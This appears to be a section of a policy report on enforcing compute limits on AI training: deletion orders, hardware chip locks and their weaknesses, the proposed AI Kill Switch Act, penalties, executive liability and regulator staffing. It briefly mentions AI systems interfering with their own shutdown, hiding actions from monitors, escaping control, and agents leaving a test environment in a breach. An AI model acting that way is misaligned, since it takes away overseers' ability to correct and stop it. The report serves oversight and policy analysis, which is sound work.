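In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms based on data it had allegedly collected from children without parental consent.

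These orders concern how a company obtained its data, so they wouldn't apply to a laboratory that trained too large a model on lawful data. Both were settlements, which makes them weaker evidence of what a court would impose on a company that contested the case. They also came after training had ended. Deleting a model harms others only if someone uses it, so deleting one that has never left the laboratory affects no customers.

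Erasing a model's files takes minutes, but officials can't easily prove that no copy survives. They can search the developer's storage for files with the same digital fingerprint, but a copy with even one changed weight would have a different fingerprint. Officials could at least require a sworn statement that no copies remain, so that whoever signed it could be prosecuted if one turned up. They also have to keep a sealed copy themselves until the case ends, because the files are their best evidence.

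### Chip locks

All these methods require someone to act against the developer after officials discover the run. A chip lock would instead stop the chips if officials did nothing. It would work in four steps:

1. A licensing body signs a message that names a chip and states how much computation it may do and how many other chips it may work with.
2. The chip checks the signature with a key built into its hardware.
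3. The chip counts its operations and subtracts them from its allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or refuses to join a large group until it receives a new licence.

The shorter the allowance, the sooner a refusal to renew takes effect. With a 30-day allowance renewed on day 30, officials who discovered the example run on day 31 would have to wait until day 60 for it to stop. Weekly allowances would cut the wait to a week at most, but a fault at the licensing body would also stop lawful users sooner.

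Some parts of such a lock already exist. Many AI chips check signatures on their firmware, and Nvidia's software for sharing a chip between virtual machines slows down if it can't get a licence. But no complete lock appears to be in use on a frontier cluster. The secure processor in the flexHEG design could also control which other chips an AI chip communicates with, and Scher and Thiergart suggest an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

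An earlier Nvidia restriction shows how a lock can fail. In February 2021 the company launched a graphics card that ran at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A month later Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had found a way around it on most later cards. A licence lock wouldn't have to recognise a particular workload, but chip owners would have the same reason to defeat it.

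Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing and testing one version would take under two years, so the first devices might be ready by late 2028 if work began now. If the world then had 5 million AI chips in 625,000 servers, crews fitting 1,000 servers a day would need nearly two more years, finishing in 2030. If instead only new chips had locks and old ones lasted five years, the change would take until about 2033. Owners who wanted to avoid locks could keep their old chips longer, and 5 percent of the original stock would be enough for seven example runs.

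Anyone who stole the licensing body's signing key could unlock any chip. Requiring several separate bodies to sign each licence would reduce that risk, but an attacker could still take the licensing system offline and halt lawful data centers once their allowances ran out. A lock that limited only how many chips could work together would do less damage in such an attack, since smaller groups of chips could keep serving customers.

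Foreign buyers may not trust a chip that depends on permission from Washington. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, which the company denied. A year later, after the US government restricted foreign access to some AI models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of a US technology "kill switch", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). A mandatory lock would make such talk much harder to rebut, and might lead buyers to choose Chinese chips, which US officials couldn't lock.

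### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 and still in committee in late November, would require companies to be able to shut down their own systems. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government wouldn't get direct access to a developer's servers.

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and meet the cost and revenue tests described in the first section. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

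The bill would require companies to be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. CISA would also consider requiring milder measures, such as reducing a system's computing power or switching users to an earlier version. It would publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, but the bill doesn't expressly require companies to test their shutdown switches. OpenAI's failed shutdown in September is a good argument for regular drills.

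The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or escaping control, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have to answer within five days. The company would have to obey the order in the meantime.

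Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, responding to the general worry about slowing AI: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Thierer's first point is stronger for sudden attacks than for a training run, which gives officials weeks to act.

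However, the bill probably wouldn't stop the example run, because it doesn't mention training, covers only systems already offered to others and doesn't treat exceeding a compute limit as an incident. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would even cover the Hugging Face breach, since it excludes structured testing. Officials could argue that the breach stopped being a test once the agents left the controlled environment, but one of the models involved was unreleased and so might still fall outside the bill.

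The bill might affect training in a narrower case. If a system already on sale caused an incident, the Secretary could order "proportionate" action. The bill's listed measures are only examples, so officials might order the company to stop training that system further. The company would have to preserve the system's weights, which would help investigators but also leave the company able to resume training later.

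To cover unauthorized runs, Congress would have to add training to the list of activities a company must be able to stop, and apply that duty before a model earns any revenue. It would also have to let officials order a halt to unlicensed training and put the preserved checkpoints under seal.

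## Punishing violations: fines, prison and personal liability for executives

A developer that can resume a halted run from a saved checkpoint will stay halted only if the consequences of resuming outweigh the benefits. As of early December 2026, the penalties in force in the EU and the United States are unlikely to ensure that. They mostly apply to companies that fail to report something or that supply chips or computing power to prohibited customers, and none applies to a developer simply for training too large a model. Several bills in Congress would add prison terms, but of the bills compared below, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose them for unauthorized training itself.

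### Penalties in force and proposed

| Law or bill | Conduct punished | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the duties on general-purpose models, or refusing the Commission information, access or a requested measure | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Missing or false safety documents, unreported incidents, or failure to follow the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force |
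| New York's RAISE Act | Missing reports or false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US export-control law | Exporting, or giving foreign access, without a required licence | Civil: about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal, if willful: $1 million and 20 years in prison | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | Civil: $10 million per violation per day. Criminal, if willful: $1 million and 10 years in prison | In committee |
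| | Other violations | $1 million per violation per day | |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Being unable to shut down a system on sale, or defying an order to do so | Amount unclear | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing superintelligence, or developing advanced AI during a pause or without authorization | 20 years in prison, dissolution of the company, forfeiture and industry bans | In committee |

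The EU's fine penalizes developers for failing to report a training run rather than for the training itself. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently misses the day-23 deadline to declare the example run, but a developer that notifies on time can continue training to 10^26 FLOP. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model so far.

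SB 53 comes slightly closer to regulating the training run, because a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety framework. If a company promised to pause training at a certain danger level and then didn't, it could owe California up to $1 million, though it could avoid this liability by promising less in its framework.

Export-control law is the only one of the four enacted laws that allows prison sentences. It also lets BIS bar a company from receiving American goods, which may hurt the company more than a fine. BIS did this to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018 for breaking an earlier settlement, and within a month ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board and senior managers. A foreign AI developer that depends on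 Nvidia chips would be about as vulnerable to an export ban, but an American developer that buys its chips at home would have less to fear.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would reserve its heaviest penalties for people who defy an emergency order. A developer that finished an excessive training run before being served with one would face only the lesser penalties, and only if it had violated one of the bill's other duties, such as the duty to publish a safety framework.

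### The deterrence sum

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose that a forbidden run is worth $2 billion to a developer after its costs, and that the developer expects a 25 percent chance of punishment. A fine deters it only if:

fine × 0.25 > $2 billion, so fine > $8 billion

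At the FRONTIER Act's top rate of $10 million a day, a developer that defied an order for 90 days would owe up to $900 million for a single violation, about a ninth of the required amount. If officials served the order on day 31 of the example run, the developer would need only 60 more days to finish, which would cost at most $600 million in fines.

| Penalty | Largest fine | Expected cost at a 25% chance |
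|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, 90 days of defiance | $900 million | $225 million |
| EU Article 101, company with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | $375 million |
| US export controls, 32,000 chips worth $960 million | $1.92 billion | $480 million |

None of these fines would reach $2 billion even if punishment were certain, though a court might multiply the amount by counting several violations. The EU's fine would reach $8 billion only for a company with turnover of about $267 billion.

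This calculation omits several factors that would change the answer. It assumes that the developer keeps the model even when punished. If officials delete the model whenever they punish the developer, the developer gains $2 billion only in the 75 percent of cases where it goes unpunished, and the fine has to exceed $6 billion instead of $8 billion. Delay raises the required fine. For a company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a fine imposed five years later has to be about $12.9 billion to match an $8 billion fine imposed immediately.

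A company can't pay more than it has, either. The unlicensed tenant may be a new firm with $50 million in the bank, and a fine of $8 billion would deter it no more than one of $50 million. American courts might also reject the larger fine. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids forfeitures "grossly disproportional" to the offence, although it has never settled whether that protection extends to companies.

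Other losses might deter a developer more than the fine. Customers, investors, government buyers and some of the best engineers could leave a company that had broken a well-known law. However, the $2 billion figure is only an illustration, and a laboratory that expects one run to put it ahead of the whole industry might value that run at many times that amount.

The calculation also treats the company as one person. The executive who approves a run may collect a bonus and a promotion, while the shareholders pay the fine years later. This is the main argument for penalties that the company can't bear on an individual's behalf.

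### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

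The sponsors appear to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes an early summary whose definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition in the sponsors' later press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains" or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The later definition is less likely to cover models already on sale.

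Either wording would be hard to use in a criminal trial. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, and experts would disagree about whether a half-trained model exceeds humans in most domains. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove a breach of a limit on computation. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes a "rolling threshold" that the new department's secretary would set and update. The two accounts are compatible if 10^25 is only the starting figure.

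After the pause, a developer would need permission, but accounts differ on when. Roll Call reports that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide reports that they would also need authorization to develop a qualifying model. If training itself needs authorization, an unlicensed run is illegal from the first day, but if the developer only has to submit a plan, it may be able to start training before officials finish reviewing the plan.

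The bill's penalties are the heaviest in the table. A company could lose its authorization to operate, and the government could take intellectual property and assets associated with the violation. Forfeiture would then extend to legally bought chips and might also cover the model's weights. The News International also reports ten-year bans from the industry for individual employees, which a researcher in her thirties might find a more believable threat than prison.

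The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business for good. American companies normally get their charters from a state, so a federal court would probably have to order the dissolution or make the state carry it out. The punishment is hard to undo if the court was wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing of the firm was left.

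"Certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals," in Tom's Guide's words, would face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. The first group would include a chief executive who approved the run, and probably a head of research with authority to stop it. An engineer who launched the job on instructions seems to fall outside it, though she might still face the industry ban. "Unaffiliated individuals" would cover someone who trained a model without a company, such as a person renting chips under a false name. Harder cases include a board member who voted for the budget and a vice-president who controlled the cluster but not the research plan. A law with such long prison terms should list the covered positions or define them by the power to stop a run.

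Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call he wanted a "more measured approach".

The November elections improved the bill's prospects without making it likely to pass. Democrats won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for putting a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. Both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, remain in committee and face the same 3 January deadline as the other bills. The News International notes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill. Even if all 56 Democratic senators supported it, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a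 filibuster, and President Trump could still veto it.

### How this compares with nuclear law

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes 20 years in prison as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Landes attributes this comparison to press coverage, but the bill's sponsors made it themselves.

The Atomic Energy Act is harsher. Anyone who makes or possesses an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million. The sponsors may have been thinking of a different statute, which sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

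The Atomic Energy Act's ban on willfully running a reactor without a licence is a closer match for an unlicensed training run, because the legality of running a reactor or a large training run can depend on a permit. Violating the ban carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The AI bill's maximum sentence is twice that 10-year maximum, and would apply to reckless as well as willful violations.

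Nuclear law also requires directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies to make sure the regulator knows about any defect they learn of that could create a substantial safety hazard. An officer who knowingly fails to do so can personally owe a civil penalty. A similar duty would suit AI laboratories. It would apply to any executive who learned that a training run had passed its limit, including one who had no part in starting it.

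### When an executive blames a subordinate

Suppose a laboratory has a licence for a training run of up to 10^25 FLOP. Its head of training lets the run exceed that limit on day 9, and inspectors discover this on day 30. The chief executive says the head of training did this without telling her. Whether she is liable depends on how the law defines the offence.

If the law requires a willful violation, as the criminal parts of export-control law and the FRONTIER Act do, prosecutors generally have to prove that the executive knew about the conduct and knew it was unlawful. An organisation chart won't prove this, but her reply to a day-12 progress report on the training run might. She also can't protect herself by arranging not to know. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described a person as willfully blind if she believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately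 avoids confirming it. Telling her staff to stop sending usage reports after a first warning would look like willful blindness.

Recklessness, the standard reported for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is easier to prove. A reckless person consciously ignores a substantial risk. If an engineer told the chief executive on day 12 that the job hadn't stopped and she did nothing, prosecutors could call her reckless without showing that she confirmed it was still running. If nobody warned her and she ran the company badly, she was probably only negligent, and her defence would succeed.

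The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from American food and drug law, would make that defence much weaker. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president after the company shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. John Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but the Court held that prosecutors only had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it.

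Under the Park doctrine, a court would convict the laboratory's chief executive unless she could show, for instance, that her staff had falsified the usage reports so well that no reasonable control would have exposed them. But courts have accepted this kind of liability mainly for minor crimes. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court treated a ten-year maximum sentence as a sign that Congress wanted proof of a guilty mind. A judge would be very reluctant to read the doctrine into a law with 20-year sentences. Congress can adopt the doctrine explicitly, as it did by naming "any responsible corporate officer" in the Clean Water Act, and it could attach a short sentence or a fine.

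Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must sign a certification of its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so willfully carries up to 20. An AI law could require an AI developer's chief executive to certify every month how much computation each large training run had used.

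An executive who signs a false certificate can still claim that a subordinate hid the truth, because prosecutors have to prove that she knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. Five of his former finance chiefs admitted taking part in a huge accounting fraud, and several testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him. Legislators could reduce this problem by making executives certify that they had personally taken specific steps, such as comparing the run's logged chip-hours with the electricity bill. An executive who signed that statement without making the comparison couldn't blame a subordinate, because she would know she hadn't done it.

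Britain's rules for senior managers in finance assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator must prove the failure, because Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove their innocence. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over an IT migration that locked customers out of their accounts. He had relied on a supplier's assurances without checking them well enough.

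Under such rules, the laboratory would have named one person responsible for keeping training runs within their limits. If that was the chief executive, she would have to show the regulator her controls, such as an automatic stop at 10^25 FLOP and a weekly report from someone outside the training team. If it was the head of training, the regulator would mainly pursue him and would ask only whether the chief executive had supervised him properly. For a compute limit, the British approach looks more workable than a long prison sentence, because the regulator can penalize careless managers without convincing a criminal jury.

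### How often executives face punishment

Article 101, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at companies, so they are unlikely to lead to executives being convicted. People go to prison for export offences, but most seem to be traders, smugglers and owners of small firms, not heads of large technology companies.

The law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 agreements between 2001 and 2014 in which American prosecutors deferred or dropped charges against companies. Prosecutors charged individuals in about a third of those cases, 414 people in all, and only 26 of them were chief executives. The figures suggest that a chief executive can reasonably expect any penalty to fall on the company. They don't prove that prosecutors let people off, because some of the cases without individual charges may have had no guilty executive.

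Even when executives are punished, their sentences are usually short. Two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison after a 2010 salmonella outbreak sickened thousands of people. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016 under the Park rule. In 2013, Britain made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior banker to cause a bank's failure through a reckless decision, but prosecutors don't appear to have used the law.

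The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is perhaps the closest parallel to a cloud company that ignores customer checks. In 2023 it agreed to pay more than $4 billion for offences that included failing to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to his part in that failure and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Executives with political connections might therefore be less deterred by the prospect of conviction, even if they were certain to be convicted.

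### Certain punishment and severe punishment

In the deterrence calculation, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. Raising the chance to 50 percent cuts the fine needed to deter the $2 billion run from $8 billion to $4 billion, and raising it to 80 percent cuts the fine to $2.5 billion. Research on real offenders suggests that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught is a much better deterrent than severe punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little.

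Most of that evidence concerns crimes such as theft and drunk driving. An AI company has lawyers and financial analysts, so it may respond to the size of a penalty more than a burglar does. But the evidence on companies is similar. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed studies of corporate crime in 2016 and found little evidence that new laws or punishments alone deterred much. Combinations of measures, such as inspections backed by penalties, worked better. The studies varied widely in quality and mostly covered ordinary regulatory offences.

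Some of the cleanest evidence comes from workplace safety, because California has chosen some firms for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared inspected firms with similar ones that inspectors hadn't visited. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The fines are usually small next to a firm's income, so the visits probably caused much of the drop in injuries. In a later study, Johnson found that one press release about a serious safety violation improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have.

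Publicizing violations costs a regulator little and would probably work well on laboratories that compete for customers and staff. It would do little to deter an unknown firm with a hidden cluster. Such a firm is unlikely to be discovered, so a regulator with a limited budget would deter it better by hiring investigators than by asking Congress to raise a 10-year sentence to 20.

Nobody has tested any of this on unauthorized training runs. Perhaps only a handful of companies could carry out the example run, and one company's decision could depend on the beliefs of two or three people. Average effects from thousands of factories are a poor guide to what those people would do, especially if they think a rival is about to build the same model.

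### Objections to personal liability, and replies

Personal liability may produce scapegoats. A company can offer prosecutors a middle manager and protect the people who set the targets, and judging by Garrett's figures, prosecutors often end up with junior defendants. Naming the responsible executive in advance, as British banks do, makes this harder, since the company can't choose the culprit after the violation. But a laboratory could still give the title to someone with no real power over the cluster, so the regulator should be able to reject a nomination and should ask for proof that the person can stop a run.

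Fear of prison may also make people keep quiet. Staff who might be charged have good reason not to keep written records, and an executive who discovers that a training run has exceeded its compute limit may decide to hide it. Competition law offers a partial answer. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, and to employees who cooperate. The department says applications rose from about one a year under its older policy to more than one a month. A compute law could similarly protect a laboratory or an employee who reported an overrun within, say, 48 hours and stopped the job. The protection should end if the laboratory keeps the extra training, since otherwise it could profit from a deliberate overrun by reporting it.

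Executives and researchers might move abroad. American law can still apply to US citizens who leave, but extraditing them could be difficult. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and few countries, if any, punish a training run for its size. Casar acknowledged that some people in the tech industry oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. A developer that left would still need chips, investors and customers, and governments could make access to them conditional on obeying the limit. This would work better against a company that hopes to sell its model in America or Europe than against one backed by a state that doesn't care about either market.

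Severe penalties could also discourage lawful research. A 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so most university projects are far below the reported threshold. The ban on precursor characteristics is more worrying, because safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive people to study how deception arises and how to detect it. Unless the bill exempts such work, a cautious university lawyer might forbid it. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but researchers would need a firmer assurance, such as a written exemption for registered experiments or a right to ask the department for a binding answer before they start.

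## Whether the tools work together: staff, timing and falling compute needs

Penalties deter few developers who don't expect to be caught. No single tool is likely to catch most violators, but several imperfect tools together might, if they rely on different evidence and an agency has enough skilled staff to follow up. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have enough such staff. Detection is also getting harder because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability.

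### Independent checks and shared records

Suppose a regulator has three checks, each of which catches 40 percent of violators. If the checks are independent, a violator has a 0.6 chance of escaping each one, and together they catch 78 percent:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

Now suppose that all three rely on the same chip registry, and only half of the violators have their chips in it. Each check catches 80 percent of the registered violators and none of the others, so it still catches 40 percent of all violators on its own. Together the three catch just under 50 percent. A fourth check based on the same registry would add less than half a percentage point. An informant programme that caught 40 percent of violators, whether or not their chips were registered, would raise the total to about 70 percent.

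Location checks, chip counts and customs comparisons all depend on some record of who should have which chips, but electricity meters and employees' reports don't. A regulator with money for one more tool should therefore choose one that would still work if the chip records were wrong.

After detecting an unauthorized run, the regulator must still prove the violation in time, get an order and make the halt last. Suppose it detects 78 percent of unauthorized runs and has an 80 percent chance of success at each of these three steps. It would stop only about 40 percent of the runs (0.78 × 0.8³). With six independent checks instead of three, it would detect 95 percent of runs but still stop only about 49 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones.

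### Where each violator is likely to be caught or missed

Even with a compute limit in force, the first section's three violators would test different parts of the system.

A regulator's best chance of detecting a laboratory that exceeds its licensed limit is to compare the licence with the laboratory's job logs, or to hear from an employee who knows the limit. The step most likely to fail is proving what the chips did.

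The cloud provider is most likely to catch the unlicensed tenant. Keeping the training stopped is the weakest step, because the tenant can move its checkpoint to another provider and resume. But detection may fail first if the tenant has split the job among several providers.

An informant or an unusual purchase is most likely to expose the firm with the hidden cluster. Officials may never find the building, especially if it is in another country. If they find it in their own country, and the law requires owners to register clusters, the missing registration could make this the simplest case of the three.

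### Staff and budgets

| Agency | Staff | Yearly budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Fewer than 200 special agents, plus licensing and other staff | $235 million in fiscal year 2026 | Export controls |
| US AI testing center | Less than a third of its UK counterpart's | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | Testing models |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, with 36 now in the evaluation unit | No separate figure found | Applying the AI Act |
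| CAC, generative AI filing | No public figure found | No public figure found | Reviewing public services, mainly for content |

BIS has the most investigators, but they are already busy with export enforcement. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. About a dozen agents work overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* lists 25 export control officers abroad, though that figure may include unfilled posts.

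The bureau has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The request would add about 290 agents, 57 analysts, and 38 engineers to serve as expert witnesses in criminal trials. A Senate Appropriations Committee bill would provide $414.2 million (committee summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

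BIS requested $303 million for 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), but received $235 million. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had set aside for the bureau, more than a tenth of its budget, as Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the new request by telling Congress that enforcement agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines. The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But fines are a poor measure of success for a training limit, because an agent who stops a run on day 10 may bring in less money than one who spends three years investigating it afterwards.

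Money wouldn't solve every problem at BIS. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left in 18 months. The Atlantic reported in November that three or four agents at a time had been guarding Lutnick instead of investigating exports. The department said these assignments were temporary and a response to credible threats against him. Four agents are about 2 percent of the total but equal about a third of the number stationed overseas.

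A more serious allegation, reported in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, is that directors did nothing after enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips. The claim comes from an anonymous former employee and is hard to check. The public record confirms a related complaint that BIS added no one to its Entity List for more than a year from October 2025. The Commerce Department's inspector general had also found in the summer that BIS hadn't done enough to keep American goods out of China, Hong Kong, Belarus and Russia, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon's Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed*. On 20 November, he opened a separate review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips.

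The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, has skills that BIS lacks. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but neither AI companies nor other agencies have any legal duty to follow its advice. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, its entire budget would rent enough computing power for about 7 percent of the example run.

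The center has also lost leaders and independence. The White House removed one director in April after four days in the job, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters of closer ties to the White House say these ties could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings.

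A House bill would give the center a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs about $100 million, but Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount. He also withdrew one that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the center can hire. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same committee that such experts can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". That could bring in people who know how a current training cluster works, but some would later return to the companies they had inspected, so the center would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

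The CAC is hard to compare because it publishes little about its staff. It has provincial offices and a lot of practice in processing applications. Its last announcement listed 357 filings and registrations over two months, or about 40 a week. But people who spend their time reviewing chatbot answers wouldn't necessarily know how to examine a cluster's job logs.

### The office in the FRONTIER Act

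The FRONTIER Act would give most of its work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write the rules for safety frameworks, license the private verifiers, receive incident reports and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. The main regulations would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

Critics object that the bill barely creates this office. As introduced, it mentions the position in one line of its definitions, which says the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The bill authorizes no money for the office, gives it little power to charge fees, and gives it no special power to hire technical experts at higher pay. An earlier draft by the same sponsors would have given similar duties to CAISI, with $100 million a year.

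Congress could still fund the office through annual spending bills, and Commerce could lend it staff from CAISSI. But a new Under Secretary would have to find staff and write complicated rules in six months, about twice the length of the example run. Lau and colleagues report that Rep. Lori Trahan's revisions would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build other AI systems, which would give the office more work.

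### What an established inspectorate looks like

Enforcing a training limit might take roughly 160 full-time inspectors in a country with 50 clusters large enough for the example run. This assumes that inspectors visit each cluster monthly, so that no 90-day run escapes a visit, and that each of the 600 visits a year takes six people two weeks, including the analysis afterwards. The total is equal to most of the agents BIS now has to cover every kind of export.

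The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, had about 2,800 staff and a budget of about $940 million in 2024. It recovered most of that budget in fees from the companies it regulates. It oversaw 94 power reactors as well as other users of nuclear material. Its new inspectors generally take about two years to qualify, so if Congress funded an AI inspectorate now, its inspectors might not be fully trained until the end of 2028.

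The commission also has the legal authority to act on what it learns. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, about a week after receiving a report that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The commission had inspectors stationed there, but it still needed the report. A similar combination of informants, resident inspectors and a quick order could stop the example run before most of its computation is done.

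Nuclear plants are in some ways easier to supervise than AI training, because they stay in one place for decades and can't be rented by the hour. An AI inspectorate might need fewer people per site if it could automate much of the monitoring, but it would also have to look for undeclared sites.

### How fast compute needs are falling

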